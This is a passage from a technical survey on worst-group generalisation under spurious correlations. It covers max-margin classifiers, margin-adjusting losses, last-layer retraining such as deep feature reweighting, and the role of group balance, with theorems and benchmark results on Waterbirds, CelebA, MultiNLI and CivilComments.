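A network with a high worst-group error may have poor features, or good features and a poor final layer. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, argue that in certain settings the bias is confined to the classification layer. They trained networks with ERM on biased data and plotted the features in two dimensions, where the four groups formed reasonably distinct clusters. The networks' scores also separated the groups, but the scores of some groups were consistently shifted.

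They tested two corrections after training. The first freezes the features and fits a new classification layer, for example on subsampled data. The second keeps the network and changes only the decision threshold, predicting the positive class when the score exceeds $t_a$ instead of zero. The threshold $t_a$ depends on the spurious attribute $a$ and is tuned on validation data.

The memorization model shows why a threshold can be enough. In the worked case with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the max-margin head scores a new example as $0.41\,x_{\text{core}} + 0.55\,a$, where $a$ is the spurious feature. Setting the threshold to $t_a = 0.55\,a$ cancels the spurious term. The error on new minority examples falls from 63% to 16%, the same as after subsampling, while the error on new majority examples rises from 1% to 16%. However, this correction requires knowing the background of every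 test image, whereas a retrained layer needs group labels only for the data it is retrained on.

Menon and colleagues found both corrections competitive with methods that change training. After a correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. The encoders were trained on the biased data before being frozen, so the result concerns fine-tuned features. The max-margin theory remains relevant because the layer at fault is the linear one it describes.

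### A different margin for each group

Reweighting fails on separable data because it leaves the constraints of the minimum-norm problem unchanged. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, looked for changes to the loss that do alter the constraints. Their vector-scaling loss for an example with margin $m$ in group $g$ is

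$$\omega_g \log\bigl(1 + e^{\iota_g - \Delta_g m}\bigr).$$

It has a weight $\omega_g$, an additive term $\iota_g$ and a multiplier $\Delta_g$. At large margins it is close to $e^{-(\Delta_g m - \iota_g - \ln \omega_g)}$. The additive term therefore loses its effect as margins grow, just as the weight does. The multiplier scales the margin itself, so its effect lasts. Kini and colleagues prove that a linear head trained on separable data with this loss tends in direction to the solution of

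$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge \delta_{g(i)}, \qquad \delta_g = \frac{1}{\Delta_g}.$$

The limit does not depend on $\omega_g$ or $\iota_g$. The balanced margin of Nagarajan and colleagues, which multiplies minority margins by a constant $c$, gives the same problem with $\delta = 1/c$ for the minority.

In the earlier two-dimensional case, the hardest majority example is at $(1, 2)$ and the hardest minority example at $(5, -2)$. If the minority must have a margin of at least $\delta$, the constraints are

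$$w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1, \qquad 5w_1 - 2w_2 \ge \delta,$$

and the solution is $w = \bigl(\tfrac{1+\delta}{6},\, \tfrac{5-\delta}{12}\bigr)$. The hard majority example on the other background, at $(1, -2)$, then has a margin of $(\delta - 2)/3$.

| Minority margin $\delta$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin at $(1, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary max-margin) | 0.33 | 0.33 | $-0.33$ |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
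| 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Training still converges to the solution in the first row when the minority example has a weight of 3, 5 or 5,000 in the logistic loss. In the memorization model with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, requiring a margin of about 4.6 on minority examples brings the weight on the spurious feature to zero and lowers minority error to 16% without discarding any data.

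Early in training, the multiplier $\Delta_g$ gives the minority less influence than it would have under the ordinary loss. When all scores are near zero, an example's gradient is proportional to $\omega_g \Delta_g$, and the minority needs a small $\Delta_g$ to end with a large margin. Kini and colleagues keep the additive term because it raises the minority's early gradients and speeds up training, though it does not affect the limit.

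They tested the loss on Waterbirds by fine-tuning a whole ResNet-50 for 300 epochs. They set $\Delta_g = (n_g/n_{\max})^{0.3}$, where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest group. For the 56 waterbirds on land, $\Delta_g$ is about 0.29, which corresponds to a required margin 3.5 times that of the largest group. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with additive terms alone, 75.4% with multipliers alone and 76.7% with both. This order matches the linear theory, though the theory doesn't cover networks whose features change.

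### Weights that keep their effect

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues keep the example weights and change the tail of the loss instead. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* they prove that if the loss falls like $m^{-\alpha}$, gradient descent on separable data converges to the unit direction $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{\bigl(y_i\, x_i \cdot \theta\bigr)^{\alpha}},$$

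where $q_i$ is the weight of example $i$. Every example affects this sum, not only the support vectors.

Their main theorem covers classes of unequal size with no spurious feature. Each class is a cluster, the two cluster centers are perpendicular, and the majority class is $\tau$ times as large as the minority. With $\alpha = 1$, the test error goes to zero for large samples if the minority's weight is about $\tau^3$. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on balanced test data when the imbalance is severe. The $\tau^3$ weight is surprisingly large, since a weight of $\tau$ already equalizes the two classes' shares of the loss.

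The cube comes from how fast margins grow. With very many features, the examples are nearly orthogonal, so each one's margin grows mostly through its own gradient. For the loss $q/m$ that gradient is $q/m^2$, so the margin and the example's contribution to the weight vector both grow like $(qt)^{1/3}$. For the minority's total contribution to match that of $\tau$ times as many majority examples, $q^{1/3}$ must equal $\tau$, so at 10 to 1 the minority examples need a weight of 1,000. With the logistic loss the margin grows like $\ln(qt)$, so no fixed weight can make up for a tenfold difference in numbers.

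The theorem explains why the weights can work, but it gives little information about the error of a linear head used in practice because it assumes more features than the cube of the number of examples. For the 4,795 images of Waterbirds, that means over 100 billion features.

The experiments used whole networks. For the spurious-correlation test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 2% of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group, until it fitted every image. The table lists worst-group accuracies from this experiment and from Kini and colleagues. The datasets differ, so accuracies can be compared only within a column.

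| Training method | Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues | CelebA subset, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.1% | 43.1% |
| Reweighted ordinary loss | not tested | 43.1% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Reweighted polynomial loss | not tested | 53.3% |
| Group DRO | 75.2% | 60.4% |
| Vector-scaling loss with group DRO | 78.9% | 58.2% |
| Polynomial loss with group DRO | not tested | 66.5% |
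| Subsampling | not tested | 72.1% |

Reweighting the ordinary loss had no effect on the worst group, as the theory predicts, but both modified losses helped. Subsampling helped far more, although it left only about 132 images to train on and its results varied widely between runs (a standard error of 8.6 points). Early stopping also restored much of the effect of the weights. In a separate comparison of average accuracy on balanced test data, the reweighted ordinary loss reached 84.9% with early stopping, while the polynomial loss with squared weights reached 82.7% without it.

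### When the max-margin head is the best one

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that under some conditions the max-margin solution is the best linear classifier for the worst group, whereas the results so far concern cases where it is a problem. Under the conditions they identify, nobody needs group labels, subsampling or a special loss.

They assume that the four groups are each spread equally in every direction and differ only in their centers. The core feature shifts a group's center by $\mu$, and the spurious feature shifts it by $\psi$ in a perpendicular direction. Multiplying each example by its label centers the majority at $(\mu, \psi)$ and the minority at $(\mu, -\psi)$. If a head of length 1 points at an angle $\theta$ from the core direction, the average margins of the two groups are $\mu\cos\theta + \psi\sin\theta$ and $\mu\cos\theta - \psi\sin\theta$. Any tilt lowers one of them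 below $\mu$, so the head with $\theta = 0$, which ignores the spurious feature, has the lowest worst-group error.

The max-margin head depends on the smallest margins, not the average ones. Let $M_{\text{maj}}$ and $M_{\text{min}}$ be the distances from a group's center to its most extreme training point in a given direction. The smallest margins are then approximately

$$\mu\cos\theta + \psi\sin\theta - M_{\text{maj}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mu\cos\theta - \psi\sin\theta - M_{\text{min}}.$$

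If the extremes are equal, the lower of these two is largest at $\theta = 0$, and the max-margin head is the best for the worst group. This holds even if one group is a hundred times larger, because group size affects the head only through the extremes. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the max-margin head converges to this solution whenever the gap $M_{\text{maj}} - M_{\text{min}}$ becomes negligible compared with $2\psi$. Uniform distributions satisfy this condition.

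The main theoretical argument for max-margin heads is that, under the conditions of Chaudhuri and colleagues, separating the data with the largest possible margin removes the majority group's influence. A method that minimizes average loss without reaching the max-margin limit gives the majority more influence. The fine-tuned ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues fit this pattern. Networks trained with a heavy penalty or for a single pass through the data had far lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than the network that had fitted every example.

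If the majority has more extreme points, the optimal $\theta$ is no longer zero. The head tilts until the smallest margins in the two groups are equal, at $\sin\theta = (M_{\text{maj}} - M_{\text{min}})/(2\psi)$, but never past the best direction for the majority alone, where $\tan\theta = \psi/\mu$. For Gaussian groups of 900 and 100 examples, $M_{\text{maj}} - M_{\text{min}}$ is about 0.65. With $\mu = 5$, the spurious weight is then 11% of the core weight if $\psi = 3$, and 20% if $\psi = 1$, where the tilt reaches its limit.

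Even this tilted head misclassifies only about 1 in 800,000 new minority examples when $\psi = 1$, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for the untilted head. As in the two-dimensional case, a new minority example is misclassified only if it is more extreme than those in the training sample, which is rare when there are few features and many examples. Subsampling provably lowers worst-group error in this case, but the tilt in the theorem is far too small to produce the 30% to 60% error rates of real networks.

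For Gaussian groups whose sizes keep a fixed ratio, the gap also shrinks as the dataset grows, roughly like $\ln(\text{ratio})/\sqrt{2\ln n}$. At 9 to 1, it falls from about 0.65 with 900 majority examples to about 0.44 with a million. In the Gaussian example that Chaudhuri and colleagues use against the max-margin head, the minority's share instead goes to zero and the spurious feature grows as the sample grows. Even with a bounded distribution, the head can be poor on a small sample, because a small minority may contain no hard examples.

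Discarding data can also do harm. When two classes differ in size and have no subgroups, the max-margin boundary shifts toward the smaller class by about half the difference between how far each class's most extreme points reach. Subsampling removes this shift for Gaussian data. For uniform data, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least nearly 1/16, the subsampled boundary is no closer to the optimum than the boundary fitted to all the data.

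They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each dataset, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer to a group-balanced subsample. They compared this model with the original fine-tuned one, then repeated the comparison using only the four highest-variance directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space, which account for about 99% of the variance.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
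| ERM, all features | 63% | 36% |
| Balanced subsample, all features | 88% | 83% |
| ERM, four features | 66% | 40% |
| Balanced subsample, four features | 89% | 83% |

A linear classifier on four features can't memorize individual images, yet it fails on the minority almost as badly as the full network, so memorization by the head isn't necessary for the failure on these features. The experiment doesn't test the theory's positive claim, because the encoder had already adapted to the biased images and nothing shows that the four features separate the training set. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest only that the long tails of these features might contribute to subsampling's success.

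### Memorization with a reliable core feature

The memorization theorem of 2020 requires a noisy core feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear model in which the core feature is almost perfectly reliable but the spurious one is larger. It proves that the model ends up relying only on the core feature if there are no example-specific noise features, but that with enough of them the model fits all the training data and predicts the spurious attribute on every new example.

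In the simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and was scaled up by a factor of 5. Two models, one trained with noise features and one without, both learned the spurious feature first. The model without noise features could fit the minority examples only by using the core feature, and it learned to do so. The model with noise features memorized the minority examples instead, and its loss fell to zero, which left no gradient to make it learn the core feature.

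Suppose a dataset has 900 majority and 100 minority examples, a core feature of size 1, a spurious feature of size 5 and orthogonal noise vectors. If the noise vectors have a squared length of 100, the max-margin head gives a new minority example a margin of $+0.61$. At a squared length of 1,000, the margin is $-0.28$, and the sign changes near 474. Large spurious features and some capacity to memorize are therefore not enough to make the head fail on minority examples. The noise must also be large enough for the head to memorize training examples with only a small increase in weight norm.

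The theorem's condition on the number of noise features, $d \gg \log n$, is too weak for its conclusion. When a linear head has far fewer features than training examples and classifies all those examples correctly, standard generalization bounds imply that it will correctly classify nearly all new examples from the same distribution, including most of a 10% minority. The harmful case requires the number of noise features to be at least roughly comparable to $n$. Some frozen encoders meet this condition on small datasets, but many do not.

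Bayat and colleagues also propose memorization-aware training, a remedy for whole networks. For each training example, the method uses the prediction of a second model that did not train on that example. If the prediction is wrong, the method shifts the network's scores so that the example counts for more. With group labels used only to choose among models, worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. Because the shift is additive, the result of Kini and colleagues implies that it would not change the classifier a linear head converges to on separable data. The method also uses early stopping, which may be essential to its success.

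### Evidence from heads on fixed features

Most theorems in this dispute concern linear classifiers on fixed inputs, while most of the experiments trained whole networks. The image benchmark results of Kini, Wang, Bayat and their colleagues come from training whole networks, as do nearly all of Pham's. Pham also trained heads on frozen features in a test with random combinations of pretrained ResNet-18 outputs. Menon and Chaudhuri each retrained a head on frozen features, but from encoders that had first been trained on the biased data.

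Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, checked how close such retrained heads come to the max-margin solution. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 and BERT on four benchmarks, froze the features, and fitted a new last layer to held-out data by stochastic gradient descent without a penalty. Citing the result of Chaudhuri and colleagues, they had expected the head to approach the max-margin solution and therefore be more robust. Convergence was extremely slow, and the smallest training margin predicted group accuracy poorly. They attribute the gains from retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out data.

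Retraining data are also often not separable, so there is no max-margin head to approach. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) place last-layer retraining between the case of unlimited data, where loss weighting is optimal, and the case of separable data with many features, where loss weighting is ineffective.

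## Retraining the last layer of real encoders (2022 to 2025)

Most image experiments so far trained the encoder and the head together, so either could have caused the low worst-group accuracy. Menon and colleagues had separated the two by freezing the features and fitting a new head on training data. Later work fitted the new head on held-out data instead, and the choice of data affected the results.

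### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained network on the biased training data with ERM. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head and run the validation examples through the frozen encoder.
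3. Subsample the validation examples so that all groups are the same size.
4. Scale each feature to mean zero and unit variance, then fit logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws and average the ten weight vectors.

To choose the penalty strength, they fitted heads on half of the validation set and compared worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the head on the whole validation set.

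They tested DFR on the three usual benchmarks and on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

| Benchmark | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Worst group, group DRO | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
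| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new heads came within three points of group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. They lost about four points of average accuracy on the image datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues inferred from these results that ERM had learned the core features well enough and that the problem was mainly in the last layer's weights.

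A second experiment supports this inference without any refitting. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds pasted onto a plain gray background. For a network trained with no minority images, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. The original last layers therefore did respond to the bird, but the background outweighed it. The network's score for a complete image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as expected if the last layer adds two nearly separate signals.

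Kirichenko and colleagues then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on images without birds, so the network now relied on the bird. This is hard to reconcile with explanations in which a network relies on the background because it is the simpler feature, since a fixed difference in simplicity should favor the same feature in both tasks.

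They also revisited the stacked images on which Shah and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias, with a digit above a second, harder picture that determines the label. When the digit agreed with the label on every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head fitted on balanced data still reached high accuracy when the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing. But a control network, trained on the top digits alone and then given a new head, did about as well as the networks that had seen both halves, reaching 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on photographs. At perfect correlation, the new head may therefore simply be using general-purpose image features. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the networks that had seen both halves beat the control and came close to the best possible accuracy.

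### Pretrained encoders and fine-tuned ones

For their main DFR results, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on the biased data before freezing it. The table gives worst-group accuracy for encoders with and without this fine-tuning, each with a new head fitted on balanced validation data.

| Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on the biased data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
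| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the biased data from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

For Waterbirds, nearly all the useful information came from pretraining. The frozen ImageNet features already separate waterbirds from landbirds on either background, so missing information is not the main reason when a head trained on them with the biased images fails. Fine-tuning contributed more on CelebA, which has enough training images to learn hair color from scratch.

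Retraining the last layer on examples that the encoder had already seen worked less well than retraining it on held-out examples. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% when they fitted the head to a balanced subset of the encoder's training data, and 89.0% when they removed the blond men from that data and used them only to fit the head. They argue that the encoder fits the minority images it is trained on, so the features of those images no longer resemble those of new images from the same group, and a head fitted to them learns the wrong boundary.

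The balanced Waterbirds set has about 500 images and the ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features, so the data are separable if the feature vectors are linearly independent. Removing the L1 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. A head can therefore be fairly robust even where the max-margin theory applies, provided that the groups are equal in size.

The other comparison kept all the held-out data but sampled it so that each group appeared equally often during training, which has the same expected effect as reweighting. On CelebA this gave 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR, which discards the surplus examples. DFR's advantage agrees with the theory, in which discarding examples removes constraints but reweighting does not. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because DFR also used the L1 penalty and averaged ten fits.

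### Training choices that change the features

Refitting the head measures what an encoder contains, so it can also show which parts of training improve the encoder. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to networks trained in different ways in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). On Waterbirds, a new head raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new heads. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from a new head, which suggests that group DRO had already found good weights for the last layer.

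Regularization also mainly affected the head. On CelebA, training without an L2 penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. Early stopping improved the original heads of several methods but made little difference to the features. In the DFR experiments on Waterbirds, the original head had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.1% with one choice of penalty, but a new head on the same encoder reached 88.0%.

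Architecture and pretraining did change the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rose linearly with the network's average accuracy. The same held for a set of satellite images but not for chest X-rays, where the original heads were already hard to improve. A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Another ConvNeXt, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94% on Waterbirds without fine-tuning on that dataset and 94.3% with it. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird species as classes, so Waterbirds is a poor test of how well a method learns features when the encoder is this strong.

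If group DRO mainly corrects the head, an ordinary head fitted on its features should fail again. *BiasFlow* (2026) reports such a test on CelebA. A ResNet-18 trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own head, but 40.7% with a new linear head fitted on the same frozen features with the biased training data. A linear probe could still predict the person's gender from these networks' features with roughly 90% accuracy. The drop is what we would expect if the encoder still represented both features and the head's training data determined which one the head used, though it might also reflect differences in optimization or margins.

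### When a new head is not enough

A new head can only use what the encoder preserves. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, asked when ERM preserves too little of the core feature, and found that the answer depends on which feature is noisier. In their model the label is a number,

$$y = x_1\beta + \epsilon_{\text{core}},$$

where $x_1$ is the core part of the input and $\beta$ is a unit vector. The spurious part is $x_2 = y\gamma^\top + \epsilon_{\text{spu}}$ during training, with $\gamma$ another unit vector, and only the noise $\epsilon_{\text{spu}}$ in use. The two noises have variances $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The network is a linear encoder followed by a linear head. The encoder has far fewer outputs than inputs, and gradient descent trains both layers on unlimited data.

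During training, $x_1\beta$ and $x_2\gamma$ are two noisy readings of the same label. The best prediction averages them, with a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

on the core reading and $1-\alpha$ on the spurious one. An encoder with a single output shows why this matters later. Its output is $\alpha\,x_1\beta + (1-\alpha)\,x_2\gamma$, and a new head can do nothing but rescale it. To bring the core signal back to full size, the head multiplies by $1/\alpha$. The spurious part, which is now pure noise, is then multiplied by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The expected squared error becomes

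$$\eta_{\text{core}}^2\left(1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right),$$

while the best possible error is $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. With a core variance of 1 and a spurious variance of 4, the error is 1.25 times the best possible. With the variances swapped, it is 5 times, although a head that rescales less can do somewhat better if the core signal is weak.

The theorems extend this to encoders with more outputs. If $\eta_{\text{core}} < \eta_{\text{spu}}$, the error after retraining is at most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the best possible, plus a term that shrinks like $1/t$ with training time. If $\eta_{\text{core}} > \eta_{\text{spu}}$, the error in the limit is at least

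$$1 + \kappa\,\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

times the best possible, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the trained encoder and on how widely the core features vary. Waterbirds falls on the favorable side, since the bird determines the label exactly and the background disagrees with it in 5% of training images.

To test the condition, Ye and colleagues flipped some of the labels in the training and retraining data, which makes the core feature noisier, and kept the test labels clean. They fitted one new head on the fine-tuned encoder and another on the same encoder before fine-tuning. On Waterbirds without flipped labels, fine-tuning raised the worse of the accuracies on the two backgrounds by 1.8 points. With 10% of labels flipped, it lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points. Fine-tuning began to hurt at 6%, just above the background's 5% noise. On CelebA,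 where they set the spurious noise to 6%, fine-tuning still helped by half a point with 10% of labels flipped, which fits the theory less well.

The freeze-then-train method keeps some features that were never trained on the biased labels. It takes the highest-variance directions of the pretrained features, freezes them as a quarter of the final features, and fine-tunes a second copy of the encoder to supply the rest. With 10% of Waterbirds labels flipped, this method scored 92.4% and ERM scored 87.6%. Using only the frozen directions scored 93.1%, so fine-tuning did not help at that noise level.

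The memorization theorem of Sagawa and colleagues also requires a noisy core feature and a nearly noiseless spurious one. Under those conditions, fine-tuning on the biased data would damage both the encoder and the head. Freezing the pretrained encoder and training only the head avoids the damage to the encoder, but not the memorization.

Networks can also discard important attributes before the last layer. For this reason, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with texture. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new head on images with altered textures raised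 this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same images raised it to 81.4%.

### Retraining without group labels

DFR needs group labels for the held-out data. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tried balancing only the classes, which requires no knowledge of the spurious feature. They retrained the heads of fine-tuned ResNet-50 and BERT encoders on half of the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Their CivilComments figures are higher than those in the DFR experiments because they use four groups instead of 16 overlapping ones.

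| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no retraining | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New head, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New head, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| New head, balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes recovered much of the benefit on CivilComments and some of it on CelebA. Few of the photographed celebrities are blond, so giving blond and dark hair equal weight raises the share of blond men from about 1% to about 3%. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing. Retraining helps on Waterbirds even without class balancing because the validation set shows each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds.

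LaBonte and colleagues started from a fully balanced set and replaced minority examples with others of the same class. Keeping a quarter of the minority examples gave, on average, 67% of the gain in worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, that quarter was 23 blond men among 368 images.

They then tested whether retraining could help without extra data by training on 95% of the training set and fitting a new head on the remaining 5%, balancing classes in both steps. This beat class-balanced ERM on the full training set on three of the four benchmarks, by up to 17 points. They called this a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since both parts of the data had the same group imbalance. They also found that the minority was overrepresented in a small set of examples on which the network and an early-stopped copy of it disagreed. Adjusting the head on such examples raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA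 to 83.9% without group labels for training, although they used some group labels to choose settings.

### A direct test of the max-margin account

Hill and colleagues tried to explain the free lunch with the max-margin theory. They hypothesized that ERM produces neural collapse, a state in which all the training examples of a class end up with nearly the same feature vector. That vector would mostly reflect the majority group, so the original head would be biased. They also hypothesized that held-out examples do not collapse, because the encoder never trained on them. Gradient descent on their features would then approach a more robust max-margin head.

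To test the first part, they measured how widely features spread within a class relative to the distance between class means, which goes to zero under collapse. They used the 100,352 values that a ResNet-50 holds before averaging over the image, so computing the measure exactly would take 150 gigabytes of memory. They instead estimated it from products with random vectors, which needs about 2 megabytes. The measure fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten. Neural collapse therefore can't explain why the original heads were biased.

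For the second part, they compared each new head's direction with that of a max-margin classifier fitted on the same held-out features. After ten times the usual number of steps, the heads had still not converged to the max-margin direction, which is consistent with the logarithmic rate of convergence.

Over three random seeds, a group's smallest margin in the held-out data correlated only weakly with the head's test accuracy on that group:

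| Benchmark | Correlation between smallest margin and test accuracy, range over groups |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| CivilComments | $-0.14$ to 0.06 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 |

Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues set the ratio of minority to majority examples to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the data that trained the network and the held-out data that retrained the head. They kept the total amount of data fixed and the classes equal. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it lowered accuracy when they were worse balanced. A head retrained at a given ratio did about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.90 to 0.96 on Waterbirds, and 0.35 to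 0.93 on CelebA. MultiNLI was an exception, because worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

Class balancing in the ERM baseline then explains the gain from retraining the head more simply. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling the smaller class more often, which lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments over a full training run. Retraining only the head avoided that loss. When Hill and colleagues used no class balancing, a head retrained on held-out data with the same imbalance never beat ordinary ERM by more than the variation between runs.

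### Heads that have not converged

In these results, the retrained heads had not reached the max-margin solution, so reaching it cannot explain their robustness. For the same reason, theorems about the max-margin limit do not directly describe heads trained for a practical number of steps.

The correlation test is weaker evidence. Hill and colleagues computed the smallest margin only over examples that the head classified correctly, so a group with many errors could still appear to have a large margin. Even a true max-margin head would not produce the correlation they looked for, because every group with a support vector has a smallest margin of exactly 1, whatever its accuracy on new examples.

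Some heads may also have had no max-margin solution to converge to. The held-out Waterbirds data had fewer images (about 960) than features (2,048), but CivilComments had about 22,600 comments and only 768 features, so linear separability is far from certain there. Hill and colleagues used only fine-tuned encoders, so the speed of convergence on purely pretrained features remains untested.

A head can also be far from the max-margin head and rely on the spurious feature just as much. In the memorization example with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the max-margin head has a core weight of 0.41, a spurious weight of 0.55 and a squared norm of 2.8. The two features account for only 0.47 of that squared norm, and the rest comes from memorizing individual training examples. A head with the same two weights and no memorization has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.47/2.8} \approx 0.41$ with the max-margin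 head. Hill and colleagues measured the distance between unit vectors, which is 1.09 for these two heads, where 0 means identical and 1.41 means perpendicular. The two heads still make the same predictions on new examples, because memorized noise doesn't carry over, and both misclassify 63% of the minority.

Stopping training before it reaches the max-margin limit can also increase reliance on spurious correlations through statistical skew, which grows with the imbalance between groups. Statistical skew, memorization and the geometric account would therefore all predict the strong effect of group balance, so this effect does not distinguish between them.

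One comparison by Hill and colleagues does favor an explanation based on constraints. On CelebA, their new heads consistently did better when they balanced the groups by discarding examples than when they drew minority examples more often or gave them larger weights, regardless of how they had balanced the data for the encoder. This gives practitioners who can label groups in a small held-out set a reason to discard the surplus, as DFR does. Holstege and colleagues fitted their whitening transformation on subsamples balanced in the same way.

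## Equal margins and whitened features (2023 to 2026)

Retraining the last layer works best when someone has labeled the groups in a held-out set. Two later papers study remedies that change the head's objective and leave the training data unchanged. Both start from the fact that the max-margin objective requires every margin to be at least 1 but doesn't penalize much larger margins.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, began with a case where the core feature alone determines the label. In a photograph of a bird, for example, the bird determines the label and the background adds no information. The memorization theorem of 2020 instead assumes a noisy core feature, so a classifier that also uses the spurious feature predicts the training labels better. Puli and colleagues asked whether logistic regression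 would still rely more on the background than on the bird, even when the head has fewer features than training examples.

### A perfect core feature

In their model an input has $d$ coordinates,

$$x = (y,\; B\,a,\; \delta), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{d-2}).$$

The core feature equals the label $y$. The spurious attribute $a$ agrees with the label on 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The factor $B$ makes the spurious feature large. The other $d-2$ coordinates are noise.

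With 1,000 training examples, 300 features and $B = 10$, Puli and colleagues trained a linear head on the logistic loss for 50,000 passes through the data. The head fitted every training example, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. It was right on about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new minority examples.

Their Theorem 1 says when the max-margin head behaves this way. Write $c$ for the core weight, $s$ for the spurious weight times $B$, and $k$ for the number of minority examples among the $n$ training examples. Then $c$ and $s$ are the amounts that the two features contribute to a majority example's margin. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that $s > c$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ whenever

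- $n > N_0$ and $k$ is below $n/10$;
- $d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n)$, so that there are many noise features for each minority example;
- $B > C_2 \sqrt{d/k}$, so that the spurious feature is large.

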